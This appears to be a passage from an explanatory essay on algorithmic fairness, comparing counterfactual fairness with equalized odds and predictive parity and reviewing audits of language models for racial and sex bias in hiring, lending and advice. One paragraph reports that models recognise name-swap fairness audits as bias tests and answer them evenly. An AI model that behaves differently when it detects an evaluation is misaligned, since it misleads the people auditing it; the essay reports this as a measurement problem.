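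The average gap understates how often the name changed the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two applications in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). It preferred the white-named applicant in 953 and the black-named applicant in 443, and these differences largely cancel out in the average. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15% of pairs. A standard that applies to each person would count all of these as failures. Some may have nothing to do with race, since two white names might also get different answers.

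Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 names on twelve invented profiles in each of three fields (hiring, lending and emergency medicine) and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned group comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Shortlisting rates for black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their race, and being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in the rankings.

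Models can also recognise this kind of test. When candidates were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them equally. When asked later about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby, so a tie may show only that the applications were otherwise the same. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised rankings that mixed stronger and weaker applications. For hiring, these rankings provided enough data to rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier work, but for lending and medicine they did not.

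### A name is not the attribute

Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same but changed the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases. For example, a woman might be described as "understanding" and a man as "technical". The design required almost 1.5 million requests to five models, each acting in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

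The researchers tested four of the models on 300 résumés, varying the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive phrases to find out which cue was responsible. The phrases made a difference in all eight combinations of model and role. The name, title and pronouns made a difference in only four, where they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. Much of the apparent effect of sex was therefore an effect of the descriptive phrases. The men also got higher salary estimates, even though most of the newer models tested by Gao and colleagues called women back more often, so an audit of one kind of answer can't replace an audit of another.

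The choice of cue can even reverse a result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, put 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. They signalled the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. For each prompt, they measured how far adding a cue shifted the model's answer. Across prompts, these shifts correlated at about 0.98 between black and white users with the same kind of cue, but at only about 0.66 between different cues for the same group. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues produced more favourable answers for black users and others produced less favourable ones.

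Tonneau and colleagues cite Kusner and colleagues when they define bias, but they change only the cue. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) also cites Kusner and colleagues, for a test that puts eight descriptions of the user in front of 30 requests for career advice. In that test, GPT-4 used more cautious wording with younger men. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines counterfactual fairness itself as an unchanged output for inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute. None of these tests accounts for how the user's career, or the question they had reason to ask, would have been different if the attribute had been different. This omission matters much more for a résumé than for a question about a symptom whose answer doesn't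 depend on race.

### Letting qualifications vary

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) comes closer to changing the attribute in the world. It uses US population data to generate 60,884 résumés in which education and experience vary with sex, race and age as they do among real workers. For each of 120 combinations of model, occupation, attribute and résumé format, it then divides the effect of sex or race on the model's score into a direct effect, an effect through qualifications, and an effect through names and addresses.

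In six of the 120, the whole effect came through education and experience, so a name swap would have missed it. In another 53, qualifications and names or addresses both contributed. Yu and colleagues regard effects through qualifications as potentially lawful, but counterfactual fairness forbids them. Their figures are averages that depend on an assumed causal diagram, so they don't show what would have happened to any one applicant.

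The two tests are also harder to tell apart when the model writes the record itself. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, job and salary. Changing "female" to "male" may lead the model to invent a different education, and then a salary to match. The paper's method lets a user remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep the effect through education.

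### Training a model to ignore the swap

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Kusner and colleagues' definition to prompts by changing the words for race or sex and keeping everything else the same. It examines how such changes affect reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model, which is a program trained on human preferences, assigns the scores.

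The reward model scored the same answer about 0.24 higher, on average, when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, and the same was true of men compared with women. A constant bonus does no harm in training, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers written for the group in the prompt, so training rewarded the language model for treating the groups differently.

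Their remedy starts from pairs of prompts that should get the same advice. If μ is the average score of the answers to one version and μ′ the average for the other, training also tries to reduce

½(μ − μ′)².

Scores for different prompts are not on a common scale, so a refined version first rewrites the answers, for example by changing "she" to "he", and then compares both sets of answers under the same prompt.

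The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, for 1,000 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful but widened the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions. The new methods slowed this widening but did not stop it. With the refined version, answers written for a prompt's own group still scored between 0.41 and 0.97 higher than rewritten answers from the other group, a smaller difference than after ordinary training. When the training data also included prompts for which race or sex should matter, the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew as large as under ordinary training.

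Yes-or-no tests can also miss a difference in written advice. Another method in the study trained the model to give each possible next word the same probability under both prompts, and the model did well on those tests. Yet when asked how to reach a savings goal, it replied to a white user that race had no bearing on it and referred a black user to black-led banks and churches.

### When error rates can be measured

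An auditor can measure equalized odds for a language model just as for any other predictor, as long as the model's answers predict something that people later verify, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or whether a patient has a disease. Career advice and suggested salaries usually have no true outcome, so there are no true or false positives to count.

Experts can supply correct answers instead, but they may disagree, so error rates based on such answers measure agreement with whoever wrote them. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which provided the profiles for Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, reports that experts agreed with its labels in 92% of lending cases, 88% of hiring cases and 67% of emergency cases. A clinician rejected three of the "clear no" labels because emergency staff decide who goes first, not whom to turn away.

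Putting names from both groups on the same invented résumés also can't show whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of real applicants. Only records of real people can show that. If the model gives both versions of every invented résumé the same answer, its error rates for the two groups will be equal, because both groups consist of the same résumés.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, report both kinds of measure for a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that makes predictions from tables instead of writing text. They used it to predict urinary tract infections in small children and reoffending in the COMPAS data. The larger of the two gaps in error rates between racial groups was 17.1 percentage points for infections and 31.5 for reoffending.

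They also measured how much the predicted probabilities changed with race, first with a plain swap that changed only race. For the second measure, they had a language model propose which other entries in the record would have been different, and discarded proposals that conflicted with a causal structure estimated from the data. They then tried to reduce the effect of race by adjusting the network's internal activity. For infections, an adjustment based on plain swaps reduced the average change in probability by 15.4 points, but accuracy fell by 5.5 points. An adjustment based on the fuller counterfactuals reduced the average change by 2.1 points and left accuracy unchanged.

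For reoffending, a strong adjustment based on plain swaps increased the effect of race by 16.5 points. Anderson and colleagues suspect this happened because the swap left other features correlated with race unchanged. They report gaps in error rates only for the original system, so their results don't show whether reducing the effect of race also brought the system closer to equalized odds.

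## Cases where the two criteria disagree

Suppose an employer is hiring electricians from two groups of 100 people, and half of each group have a talent for the work. All 50 talented people in group 0 trained and became qualified. In group 1, the training colleges turned away 20 of the 50 because of their group, so only 30 became qualified. Nobody without the talent qualified. The true outcome Y is whether a person is qualified, and the employer can identify both the qualified and the talented without error. It could hire either:

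| | Hire the qualified | Hire the talented |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from groups 0 and 1 | 50 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
| True positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| False positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | 0% and 0% | 0% and 29% |
| Share of those hired who are qualified | 100% and 100% | 100% and 60% |

Hiring everyone who is qualified and no one else satisfies equalized odds, because the employer makes no mistakes. But it is not counterfactually fair, because the 20 people the colleges turned away would have trained and been hired if they had belonged to group 0.

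Hiring everyone who is talented is counterfactually fair because group membership doesn't affect anyone's talent. But under this rule, 20 of the 70 unqualified people in group 1 are hired and none of the 50 in group 0 are, which violates both equalized odds and predictive parity.

Both policies satisfy equal opportunity because the employer hires every qualified person either way. This would change if some people could qualify without the talent. For example, if coaching had helped 10 untalented members of group 0 pass the exam, hiring only the talented would give a true positive rate of 50/60, or 83%, in group 0 and 100% in group 1.

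### Who has a claim to the job

If there are enough jobs for everyone, nobody loses by the choice. Suppose there are only 80 jobs, just enough for the 80 qualified people. A counterfactually fair employer can't favour the qualified among the talented, so it picks 80 of the 100 talented people at random. On average, it hires 64 qualified people and 16 unqualified ones, and the qualified people who miss out are 10 from group 0 and 6 from group 1.

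A defender of equalized odds will say that those 16 have the better claim because they can do the work today, and that the people the colleges turned away were wronged by the colleges, not by the employer. A defender of counterfactual fairness will reply that the qualifications partly reflect what the colleges did, so an employer that relies on them excludes the same people again. The six from group 1 are awkward for this reply, because they belong to the group the colleges mistreated and lose their jobs to a policy meant to correct that mistreatment.

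Some disagreements between the criteria are about which outcome to predict, which depends on the job. An unqualified electrician can't safely wire a house, but an apprentice needs only the talent to learn the trade. For an employer choosing apprentices, Y would be whether a person can learn the trade, and it would be 1 for all 50 talented people in each group. Hiring the talented would then predict Y perfectly and satisfy both criteria. The disagreement is hardest to avoid when the job requires something that injustice kept some people from acquiring.

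Kusner and colleagues describe a similar dispute in lending. In their example, qualified people get a job unless the employer is prejudiced against their group, and people without a job are more likely to default. They call the actual outcome, default or repayment, the ideal measure for the bank's decision. They still reject it as a basis for lending, because the protected attribute affects it through prejudice that the applicant can't control.

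They admit that a bank may think it unfair to have to lend at rates that don't match the chances of success. They reply that fairer lending could, for example, increase the number of successful businesses owned by women and in time weaken the prejudice against them, but they offer no measurements to support this. In the model of delayed impact described earlier, giving a group too many loans left it with lower credit scores than giving it none.

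### The effect of the attribute on the outcome

The conflict arises because group membership affects the outcome. A pair of linear equations shows how:

- X = αA + βU
- Y = γU + ηA.

U is a background factor such as talent, X is a feature the employer can see, and η is the effect of the protected attribute on the outcome. Since U = (X − αA)/β, the outcome is also

Y = (γ/β)X + (η − αγ/β)A.

An ordinary regression on X and A therefore recovers Y exactly. This perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, but it is not counterfactually fair, because changing a person's A from 0 to 1 changes their prediction by η. (The supplement to Kusner and colleagues' paper correctly reaches the same conclusion about counterfactual fairness, but it gives a different coefficient for U, which can't be right because Y is an exact function of X and A.)

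The counterfactually fair predictor leaves out that effect:

Ŷ = γU = Y − ηA.

Among people with the same outcome y, the counterfactually fair predictor predicts y in group 0 and y − η in group 1, so it violates equalized odds unless η is zero. In the car insurance example, where group 1 drivers lived near dangerous roads, the equation was Y = 3U + A, so η is 1. Drivers with an accident rate of 1.5 would get a prediction of 1.5 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1.

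No other function of U resolves the conflict in a useful way. If U can take any value, equalized odds requires the function to give the same prediction at γU = y and at γU = y − η, for every y. Only a constant function or one that repeats at intervals of η in γU does this, and a repeating function would put very safe drivers in the same class as very dangerous ones.

Real predictors are imperfect, and equalized odds then requires a correction of its own. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, derive it for a lender that predicts an outcome from credit ratings that depend on race. Suppose ratings average 0 in group 0 and −2 in group 1, with a variance of 1 within each group, and the outcome is the rating plus random noise that also has a variance of 1. With X as the rating, three scores rank applicants as follows:

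| Score | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | X | X |
| Satisfies equalized odds | X | X + 1 |
| Counterfactually fair | X | X + 2 |

If race lowers every rating in group 1 by 2, the counterfactually fair score adds back 2, the whole gap. The score that satisfies equalized odds adds back 1, half the gap. (The paper's formula doubles this score, to 2X and, for group 1, 2X + 2, which doesn't change anyone's rank.) In general, the equalized odds score adds back a share 1 − ρ of the gap, where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes within each group that the rating explains. Here ρ is one half.

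If the rating explained 99% of the variation, equalized odds would add only 0.02 to the ratings in group 1, while counterfactual fairness would still add 2. In this model, the two criteria therefore disagree more as predictions improve. Hardt and colleagues see it as an advantage of equalized odds that accurate predictors satisfy it more easily. A defender of counterfactual fairness would see this as a weakness, because more accurate forecasts do not correct the exclusion that lowered group 1's ratings.

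Baer and colleagues interpret the full correction as special help for a disadvantaged group, provided that the ratings are accurate. If race lowers ratings without making anyone less likely to repay, the same correction removes an error without reducing accuracy. The calculation is the same in both cases, which differ only in how race affects repayment.

### Beigang's theorem

The conflict does not depend on linear equations. Beigang proves that under certain conditions, any predictor that is counterfactually fair must violate both equalized odds and predictive parity. The hiring example has a causal diagram that shows why:

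- A → Y ← U → Ŷ

The employer bases its prediction on talent, U. Y is a collider, meaning that two arrows point to it. Baer and colleagues explain that two causes of a collider can be independent overall but become dependent once its value is known. In the example, half of each group are talented, so talent and group are independent. Among the unqualified, however, 29% of group 1 and nobody in group 0 are talented. An unqualified person in group 1 may lack qualifications because the colleges turned her away, rather than because she lacks talent. A prediction based on talent therefore depends on group once the outcome is known, which violates equalized odds.

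The prediction also violates predictive parity, because group still affects the outcome among people with the same prediction. All the talented people in group 0 are qualified, compared with 60% in group 1.

This argument requires that A affect Y and share no causes with the other variables, and that the prediction carry some information about Y. The last condition excludes policies such as refusing everyone.

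The argument also assumes faithfulness, meaning that effects along different routes don't cancel exactly. Baer and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual unless someone has arranged it. The car insurer's counterfactually fair formula, 3X − 6A, was designed to make the effects cancel, so faithfulness fails in a diagram that draws arrows from X and A to the prediction. Faithfulness can still hold in a diagram that treats the prediction as a function of U, which is what the formula calculates.

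A score based on a feature independent of race can still violate equalized odds. In Baer and colleagues' lending example, a loan's interest rate affects repayment but is independent of the borrower's race. A score based only on the interest rate would be counterfactually fair. Yet among people who repaid, those from the group with worse credit ratings may be more likely to have had a low interest rate. Scores would then differ between the groups among people who repaid, which violates equalized odds.

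If the theorem's conditions are realistic, four claims that each sound plausible can't all be true:

1. A predictor is fair only if it is counterfactually fair.
2. A predictor is fair only if it satisfies equalized odds or predictive parity.
3. The conditions of the theorem sometimes hold.
4. Even then, some useful predictor is fair.

The third claim is factual and hard to deny in general. It was false for the insurer whose drivers differed only in their taste for red cars, but it is true wherever discrimination affects who becomes qualified or who can repay. Giving up the fourth claim would mean that every useful prediction is unfair where the third claim is true. A lender that accepted this would still have to choose borrowers, and neither criterion would help it do so.

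Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, argues that a prediction can be fair without being counterfactually fair. In his example, a government department that issues driving licences measures people's driving ability to predict how many accidents they will have. A severe visual impairment reduces driving ability, and disability is a protected attribute, so the prediction is not counterfactually fair. Yet it seems fair to refuse a licence to someone who can't see the road.

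Beigang's proposed replacement, causal relevance fairness, draws on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's account of wrongful discrimination as a failure to respect someone as a person. One way to fail is to give a person's group more weight than its relevance justifies. The new criterion requires

α(Ŷ) ≤ α(Y),

where α(Ŷ) is the effect of the protected attribute on the prediction and α(Y) is its effect on the outcome. A department may take account of an impairment to the extent that it causes accidents, but no further. A school that predicted terrible results for a student because of a learning disability, when the disability had only a slight effect on performance, would violate the criterion. If the attribute has no effect on the outcome, it may have none on the prediction either, and the criterion coincides with counterfactual fairness.

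This criterion gives a sensible answer about driving licences, but it allows the employer to hire only qualified people. The colleges' exclusion kept 40% of talented people in group 1 from qualifying, and hiring only qualified people keeps the same 40% from getting a job, so the two effects are equal. The criterion measures how much the attribute affects the outcome, regardless of the reason. It therefore treats poor eyesight and exclusion by a college alike, even though the difference between them makes the hiring case contentious.

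Beigang expects the two criteria to agree in most notorious cases of discrimination, on the grounds that race, for example, does not cause reoffending. Beigang's evidence is that differences in crime rates between ethnic groups disappear after controlling for socioeconomic factors. This would rule out a direct effect of race, but not an indirect one through poverty or schooling. Kusner and colleagues count such an indirect effect as causation when someone loses a job to prejudice and then defaults on a loan because they are unemployed. If they are right, causal relevance fairness will often permit predictions that counterfactual fairness forbids.

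The earlier examples of the aptitude test and the coins are reasons to drop the second claim. Another option is to replace equalized odds and predictive parity with Beigang's matched versions, which compare only people who are alike in relevant features. Matching on talent doesn't help with the electricians, because the two groups already have the same number of talented people, and hiring those people still gives unequal error rates. Matching on qualifications would leave the exclusion out of the comparison.

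So neither of the first two claims seems true in every case. The licence example is a good reason to think counterfactual fairness is sometimes too strict. But an employer hiring apprentices would have little excuse for insisting on qualifications that the colleges had denied to one group, even though doing so would satisfy equalized odds with respect to who is qualified now.

### Does the older conflict become irrelevant?

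Kusner and colleagues think their criterion also removes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity, which arises when base rates differ. They reason that if A and Y are associated and share no causes, then A is a cause of Y, and we should not want to base decisions on Y. They propose instead to predict a quantity that A doesn't affect but is still informative about Y. Since this quantity is independent of A, they conclude that the conflict becomes "irrelevant".

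An imperfect test for electricians shows how far this is true. Suppose it passes 40 of the 50 talented people and 10 of the 50 untalented people in each group, and that the colleges turned people away regardless of how well they would do on it. Its performance depends on what the employer compares it with:

| Compared with | True positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | False positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | Share of passes that are correct, groups 0 and 1 |
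|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% |
| Qualifications | 80% and 80% | 20% and 37% | 80% and 48% |

An imperfect test can satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when the outcome is talent, for which the base rates are equal, but the same test violates both when the outcome is qualifications. The conflict over qualifications remains for an employer that needs someone to wire a house this week. Dismissing it assumes that qualifications should not decide who gets the job, which is the point in dispute.

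The employer's records show who is qualified but rarely who is talented. A causal model can't show that the groups are equally talented if it assumes talent is independent of A, as the law-school study assumed for knowledge.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) develop the same idea in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, imagining a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which protected attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. Base rates are equal there, and a predictor trained on data from that world satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. The conflict with accuracy also disappears. Judged by people's actual qualifications, hiring the talented classifies 180 of the 200 people correctly, and hiring the qualified classifies all 200 correctly. In the imagined world, where all the talented people would have qualified,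 hiring the talented classifies all 200 correctly and hiring the qualified only 180.

To use the idea in practice, a lender has to adjust its data to resemble data from the imagined world. Leininger and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In simulations, where they could generate data from the imagined world and compare them with the adjusted data, both methods came close, and the fairness criteria were met at the same time. They report similar success with real US mortgage applications. But nobody has data on mortgages in a world without discrimination, so the mortgage result can't confirm that the adjustment was right.

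Equal base rates are justified under the moral assumption that the real differences between groups come entirely from past discrimination and bias in collecting the data. This assumption may be reasonable for race and mortgages, but not for visual impairment and driving accidents, where removing the effect of the impairment would mean issuing licences according to how well people would drive if they could see. Counterfactual fairness can also allow a protected attribute to influence predictions through some routes, but equal base rates are then no longer guaranteed.

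### Two scenarios with the same statistics

An auditor who knows only each person's group, qualifications and hiring result can't tell whether the employer hired for talent. Suppose instead that group 1 had only 30 talented people, that all of them qualified, and that the employer hired another 20 people from the group to equalize the numbers. The records would be identical, with 50 people hired from each group and 20 of those in group 1 unqualified, but the employer would have hired those 20 because of their group.

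Hardt and colleagues prove that scores have the same problem, and they present this as a limit on their own criterion. They construct two scenarios in which a lender can choose between two scores. To keep the formulas short, they code A and Y as −1 or 1, with Y = 1 for people who repay. Half of the applicants belong to each group.

In Scenario I, the chance of repaying is 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1, and the lender has two features:

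- X₁ = A. It stands for something that reveals a person's group but says nothing more about repayment, such as the language spoken at home.
- X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. It depends on group only through the outcome.

The most accurate score is R* = A + X₂. It is lower for people because they belong to the group that repays less often, a practice Hardt and colleagues liken to profiling. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is R̃ = X₂, which does not use group membership.

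In Scenario II, the lender has one feature, X₃, which could be income. Income depends on group, and repayment depends only on income. The most accurate score, R* = X₃, uses income alone and doesn't seem directly discriminatory. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is R̃ = X₃ − A, which raises the scores of group −1 and lowers those of group 1. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination".

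Take an applicant from group −1 with X₂ = 1.5 in the first scenario and X₃ = 0.5 in the second:

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, R* | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, with a penalty for her group | 0.5, from income alone |
| Equalized-odds score, R̃ | 1.5, from X₂ alone | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, with a bonus for her group |
| Chance of repaying, given R* | 73% | 73% |

The numbers agree because of how Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions. In Scenario I, membership of group a makes the odds of repaying e^(2a), and observing X₂ = x multiplies them by e^(2x). The odds are therefore e^(2(a + x)), which depends only on R*, and the probability of repaying is

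P(Y = 1 | R* = r) = 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

In Scenario II, they simply make this the formula for repayment, with income in place of r.

They also give income the distribution that R* has in Scenario I. In group a, R* is the sum of a, the outcome and the noise, so it follows a mixture of two bell curves, centred on a + 1 for people who repay and a − 1 for people who default. The weights on these curves are 88% and 12% in group 1, and 12% and 88% in group −1.

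In both scenarios, group and R* now have the same joint distribution, repayment depends on R* in the same way, and the other score is R* − A. The joint distribution of outcome, group and both scores is therefore identical, so any test calculated from it gives the same result.

A regulator that required equalized odds would accept R̃ and reject R* in both scenarios. One that required calibration within groups would do the opposite. Each regulator would approve a score that ignores group in one scenario and a score that adjusts for it in the other.

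Even with the features, the regulator could not tell which causal diagram is correct, because the same set of records, containing X₁, X₂ and X₃ = X₁ + X₂, could fit both. The regulator would also have to know what the features mean and whether they affect repayment or result from it.

Scenario I requires a feature that is an effect of the outcome. Baer and colleagues give the example of an advertiser looking for programmers. Being a programmer leads people to visit a certain website, so a prediction based on those visits can satisfy equalized odds. But lenders and employers usually rely on facts that come before the outcome. Even the advertiser may record only who clicks on the advertisement. Being a programmer is then an unrecorded cause of both the visits and the clicks, and the prediction no longer satisfies equalized odds. Scenario II, in which equalized odds requires an adjustment for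 group, is therefore probably more common.

Ordinary counterfactual fairness doesn't separate the scenarios either. If the arrows represent causes and A shares no causes with the other variables, group membership affects both scores in both scenarios. Even X₃ − A has an average of 0.76 in group 1 and −0.76 in group −1. A path-specific version can separate the scenarios if it allows group membership to affect the score only through repayment in Scenario I and only through income in Scenario II. R̃ then satisfies the criterion and R* violates it in Scenario I, while the reverse is true in Scenario II. But the regulator must know which scenario applies before using this criterion.

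## When a statistical test can stand in for the counterfactual one

An auditor can check demographic parity or equalized odds from ordinary records, but needs a causal model to check counterfactual fairness. If one of the statistical criteria were equivalent to counterfactual fairness, the auditor would not need most of that model.

### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, a statistical criterion. They assume that people's background factors U are independent of the protected attribute A, so U has the same distribution in both groups. A counterfactually fair prediction depends on U in the same way whatever the value of A. The predictions therefore also have the same distribution in both groups, which is what demographic parity requires.

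Kusner and colleagues had proved something similar in the supplement to their own paper. Under their Lemma 2, a predictor satisfies demographic parity if A and X determine every background variable it uses, and if any observed variables it uses are independent of A given those background variables. The car insurer's predictor 3U is an example, because the owner's aggressiveness can be calculated exactly from the car's redness and the owner's group.

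The first condition matters when the insurer has to guess. Suppose redness predicts aggressiveness well in group 0 and poorly in group 1. The insurer's best guesses will vary widely in group 0 and stay close to the average in group 1, so more drivers from group 0 will exceed a high threshold. Rosenblatt and Witter avoid this problem in their proof by treating the prediction as a function of the true background factors, which a real insurer often doesn't know.

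Their independence assumption can also fail. Silva points out that a counterfactually fair predictor may use variables that precede the protected attribute, even if they are associated with it. Suppose one racial group is younger on average, though race does not affect anyone's age. A score based only on age is then counterfactually fair with respect to race, but acceptance rates may differ between groups. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness don't imply demographic parity either. The version that lets sex influence the choice of department at Berkeley allows men and women to be admitted at different rates.

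Rosenblatt and Witter make the more contentious converse claim, that a trivial change makes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. They call the predictor's output a background factor u and define a new predictor that returns u, so changing A while holding u fixed doesn't change the prediction. But each person gets the same prediction as before, and relabelling a prediction as a background factor doesn't stop A from affecting it. Silva calls this error reification, because it treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause.

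A small example shows what goes wrong. A college accepts the top half of each group. Four applicants from group 0 scored 90, 80, 70 and 60, and four from group 1 scored 70, 60, 50 and 40, so it accepts two from each. Here are the applicants from group 1 under two causal models:

| Actual score and decision | Had they been in group 0, by model 1 | Had they been in group 0, by model 2 |
|---|---|---|
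| 70, accepted | 90, accepted | 60, refused |
| 60, accepted | 80, accepted | 70, refused |
| 50, refused | 70, refused | 80, accepted |
| 40, refused | 60, refused | 90, accepted |

Both models fit the college's records perfectly. In model 1, belonging to group 1 lowers every applicant's score by 20 points, and the college's rule is counterfactually fair. In model 2, it lowers some applicants' scores far more than others', and every decision would have been reversed if the applicant's group had been different.

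Silva makes the same point with normally distributed scores. The predictor subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Whether this is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the score a person gets in one group and the score the same person would have got in the other. As with the car insurer's equations, no experiment can determine that correlation.

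Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that equal acceptance rates can establish little about whether decisions depend on group. If a college accepts half of each group, the share of people whose decision would be the same in either group could be anything from 0 to 100%. If it accepts a tenth of each group, their formula gives a share of at least 80%, but only because the college would refuse most people whichever group they were in.

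Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model. Their result applies when they can build "a causal model of our choice". But an applicant wants to know what would have happened in the real world, and she can't learn that from a model chosen to make the predictor fair. Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as model 1's assumption that group membership changes everyone's score by the same amount. Even so, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result and counts it against counterfactual fairness.

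The argument provides a test in one direction. If background factors are independent of A and the predictor can recover them exactly, a predictor that fails demographic parity isn't counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter rebuilt the law-school predictors and compared four groups defined by race and sex. The Level 2 predictor, based on estimated knowledge, showed no sign of a difference between the groups (p = 0.95), but the Level 3 predictor showed a clear one (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). The Level 3 equations are therefore probably wrong, since they assume that what is left of GPA and LSAT after subtracting the effects of race and sex is independent of both.

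Rosenblatt and Witter also tried an alternative that finds each student's percentile within their own group and predicts the grade at that percentile of the whole population. This method satisfies demographic parity by design, and its typical error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2. But it is counterfactually fair only if students would have had the same percentile within another group had they belonged to it.

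Bhadane and colleagues compared several definitions of fairness for the Berkeley admissions, some causal and one purely statistical. They assumed that no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and admission. Under that assumption, all the definitions can be tested the same way, by checking whether admission is independent of sex within each department. The definitions still differ, because a department that rejected some women for being women, and the same share of men for being men, would pass the test while discriminating against both.

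### Three ways the data could have arisen

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, take a different approach. They start from a causal diagram and ask which statistical criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness in that diagram. Let W be the features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, and V the features that it does. They consider three sources of bias:

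| Source of bias | Causal diagram | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | W → true outcome → recorded outcome ← A → V | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | W → outcome → inclusion in the data ← A → V | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | outcome ← W → inclusion in the data ← A → V | Calibration |

(In the second diagram, the arrow between W and the outcome may also point the other way.)

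Their example of measurement error is a crime record in which police catch offenders of one race more often, although race has no effect on who commits a crime. W and A are unrelated, so a predictor based on W flags the same share of each group. But the recorded outcome is a collider, as in Beigang's theorem, so the predictor violates equalized odds when an auditor tests it against the record.

Selection on the predictors could arise at a bank whose customers chose it partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. Customers with the same finances are equally likely to repay regardless of group, so a score that equals the chance of repaying given W is calibrated. Anthis and Veitch also state this result for yes-or-no predictions, where it can fail. If most accepted customers in one group have a 90% chance of repaying and most in the other have a 60% chance, a positive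 prediction will be correct more often in the first group.

The equivalences depend on three conditions. A must share no causes with the other variables. V must add no information about the outcome once W and A are known, a condition that Anthis and Veitch call "purely spurious" association. This excludes cases where a group is poorer because of discrimination and defaults more often because it is poorer. The last condition is faithfulness, the assumption of no exact cancellation that Beigang's theorem also requires.

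### When passing equalized odds is evidence

Equalized odds can stand in for counterfactual fairness under selection on the label. Anthis and Veitch give the example of a data set that includes only people who had laboratory tests. People with a disease are more likely to be tested, and so are people of higher socioeconomic status.

Suppose each of two groups has 100 ill and 100 healthy people, and a predictor uses only a blood marker that group membership doesn't affect. It flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. Group 0's hospital tests everybody. Group 1's hospital is poorer and tests half of the ill people and a tenth of the healthy ones. The data then look like this:

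| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 100 ill, 100 healthy | 50 ill, 10 healthy |
| People flagged | 80 ill, 20 healthy | 40 ill, 2 healthy |
| Share flagged | 50% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 95% |

The predictor is counterfactually fair, but it violates demographic parity and predictive parity in these data. The hospitals' choices made illness more common among the tested members of group 1, so the marker is more common there as well. But within both the ill and the healthy, being tested was unrelated to the marker. Comparing people with the same outcome therefore removes the distortion, so the two groups' error rates match.

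Now suppose the predictor also flags everyone from a postcode where half of group 1 and nobody from group 0 lives. The postcode is unrelated to the disease. Half of the unflagged people in group 1 now get a flag, which raises the group's true positive rate to 90% and its false positive rate to 60%. Selection can't explain the resulting gap between the groups, because it persists among people with the same outcome. A violation of equalized odds therefore shows that the predictor uses something that group membership affects.

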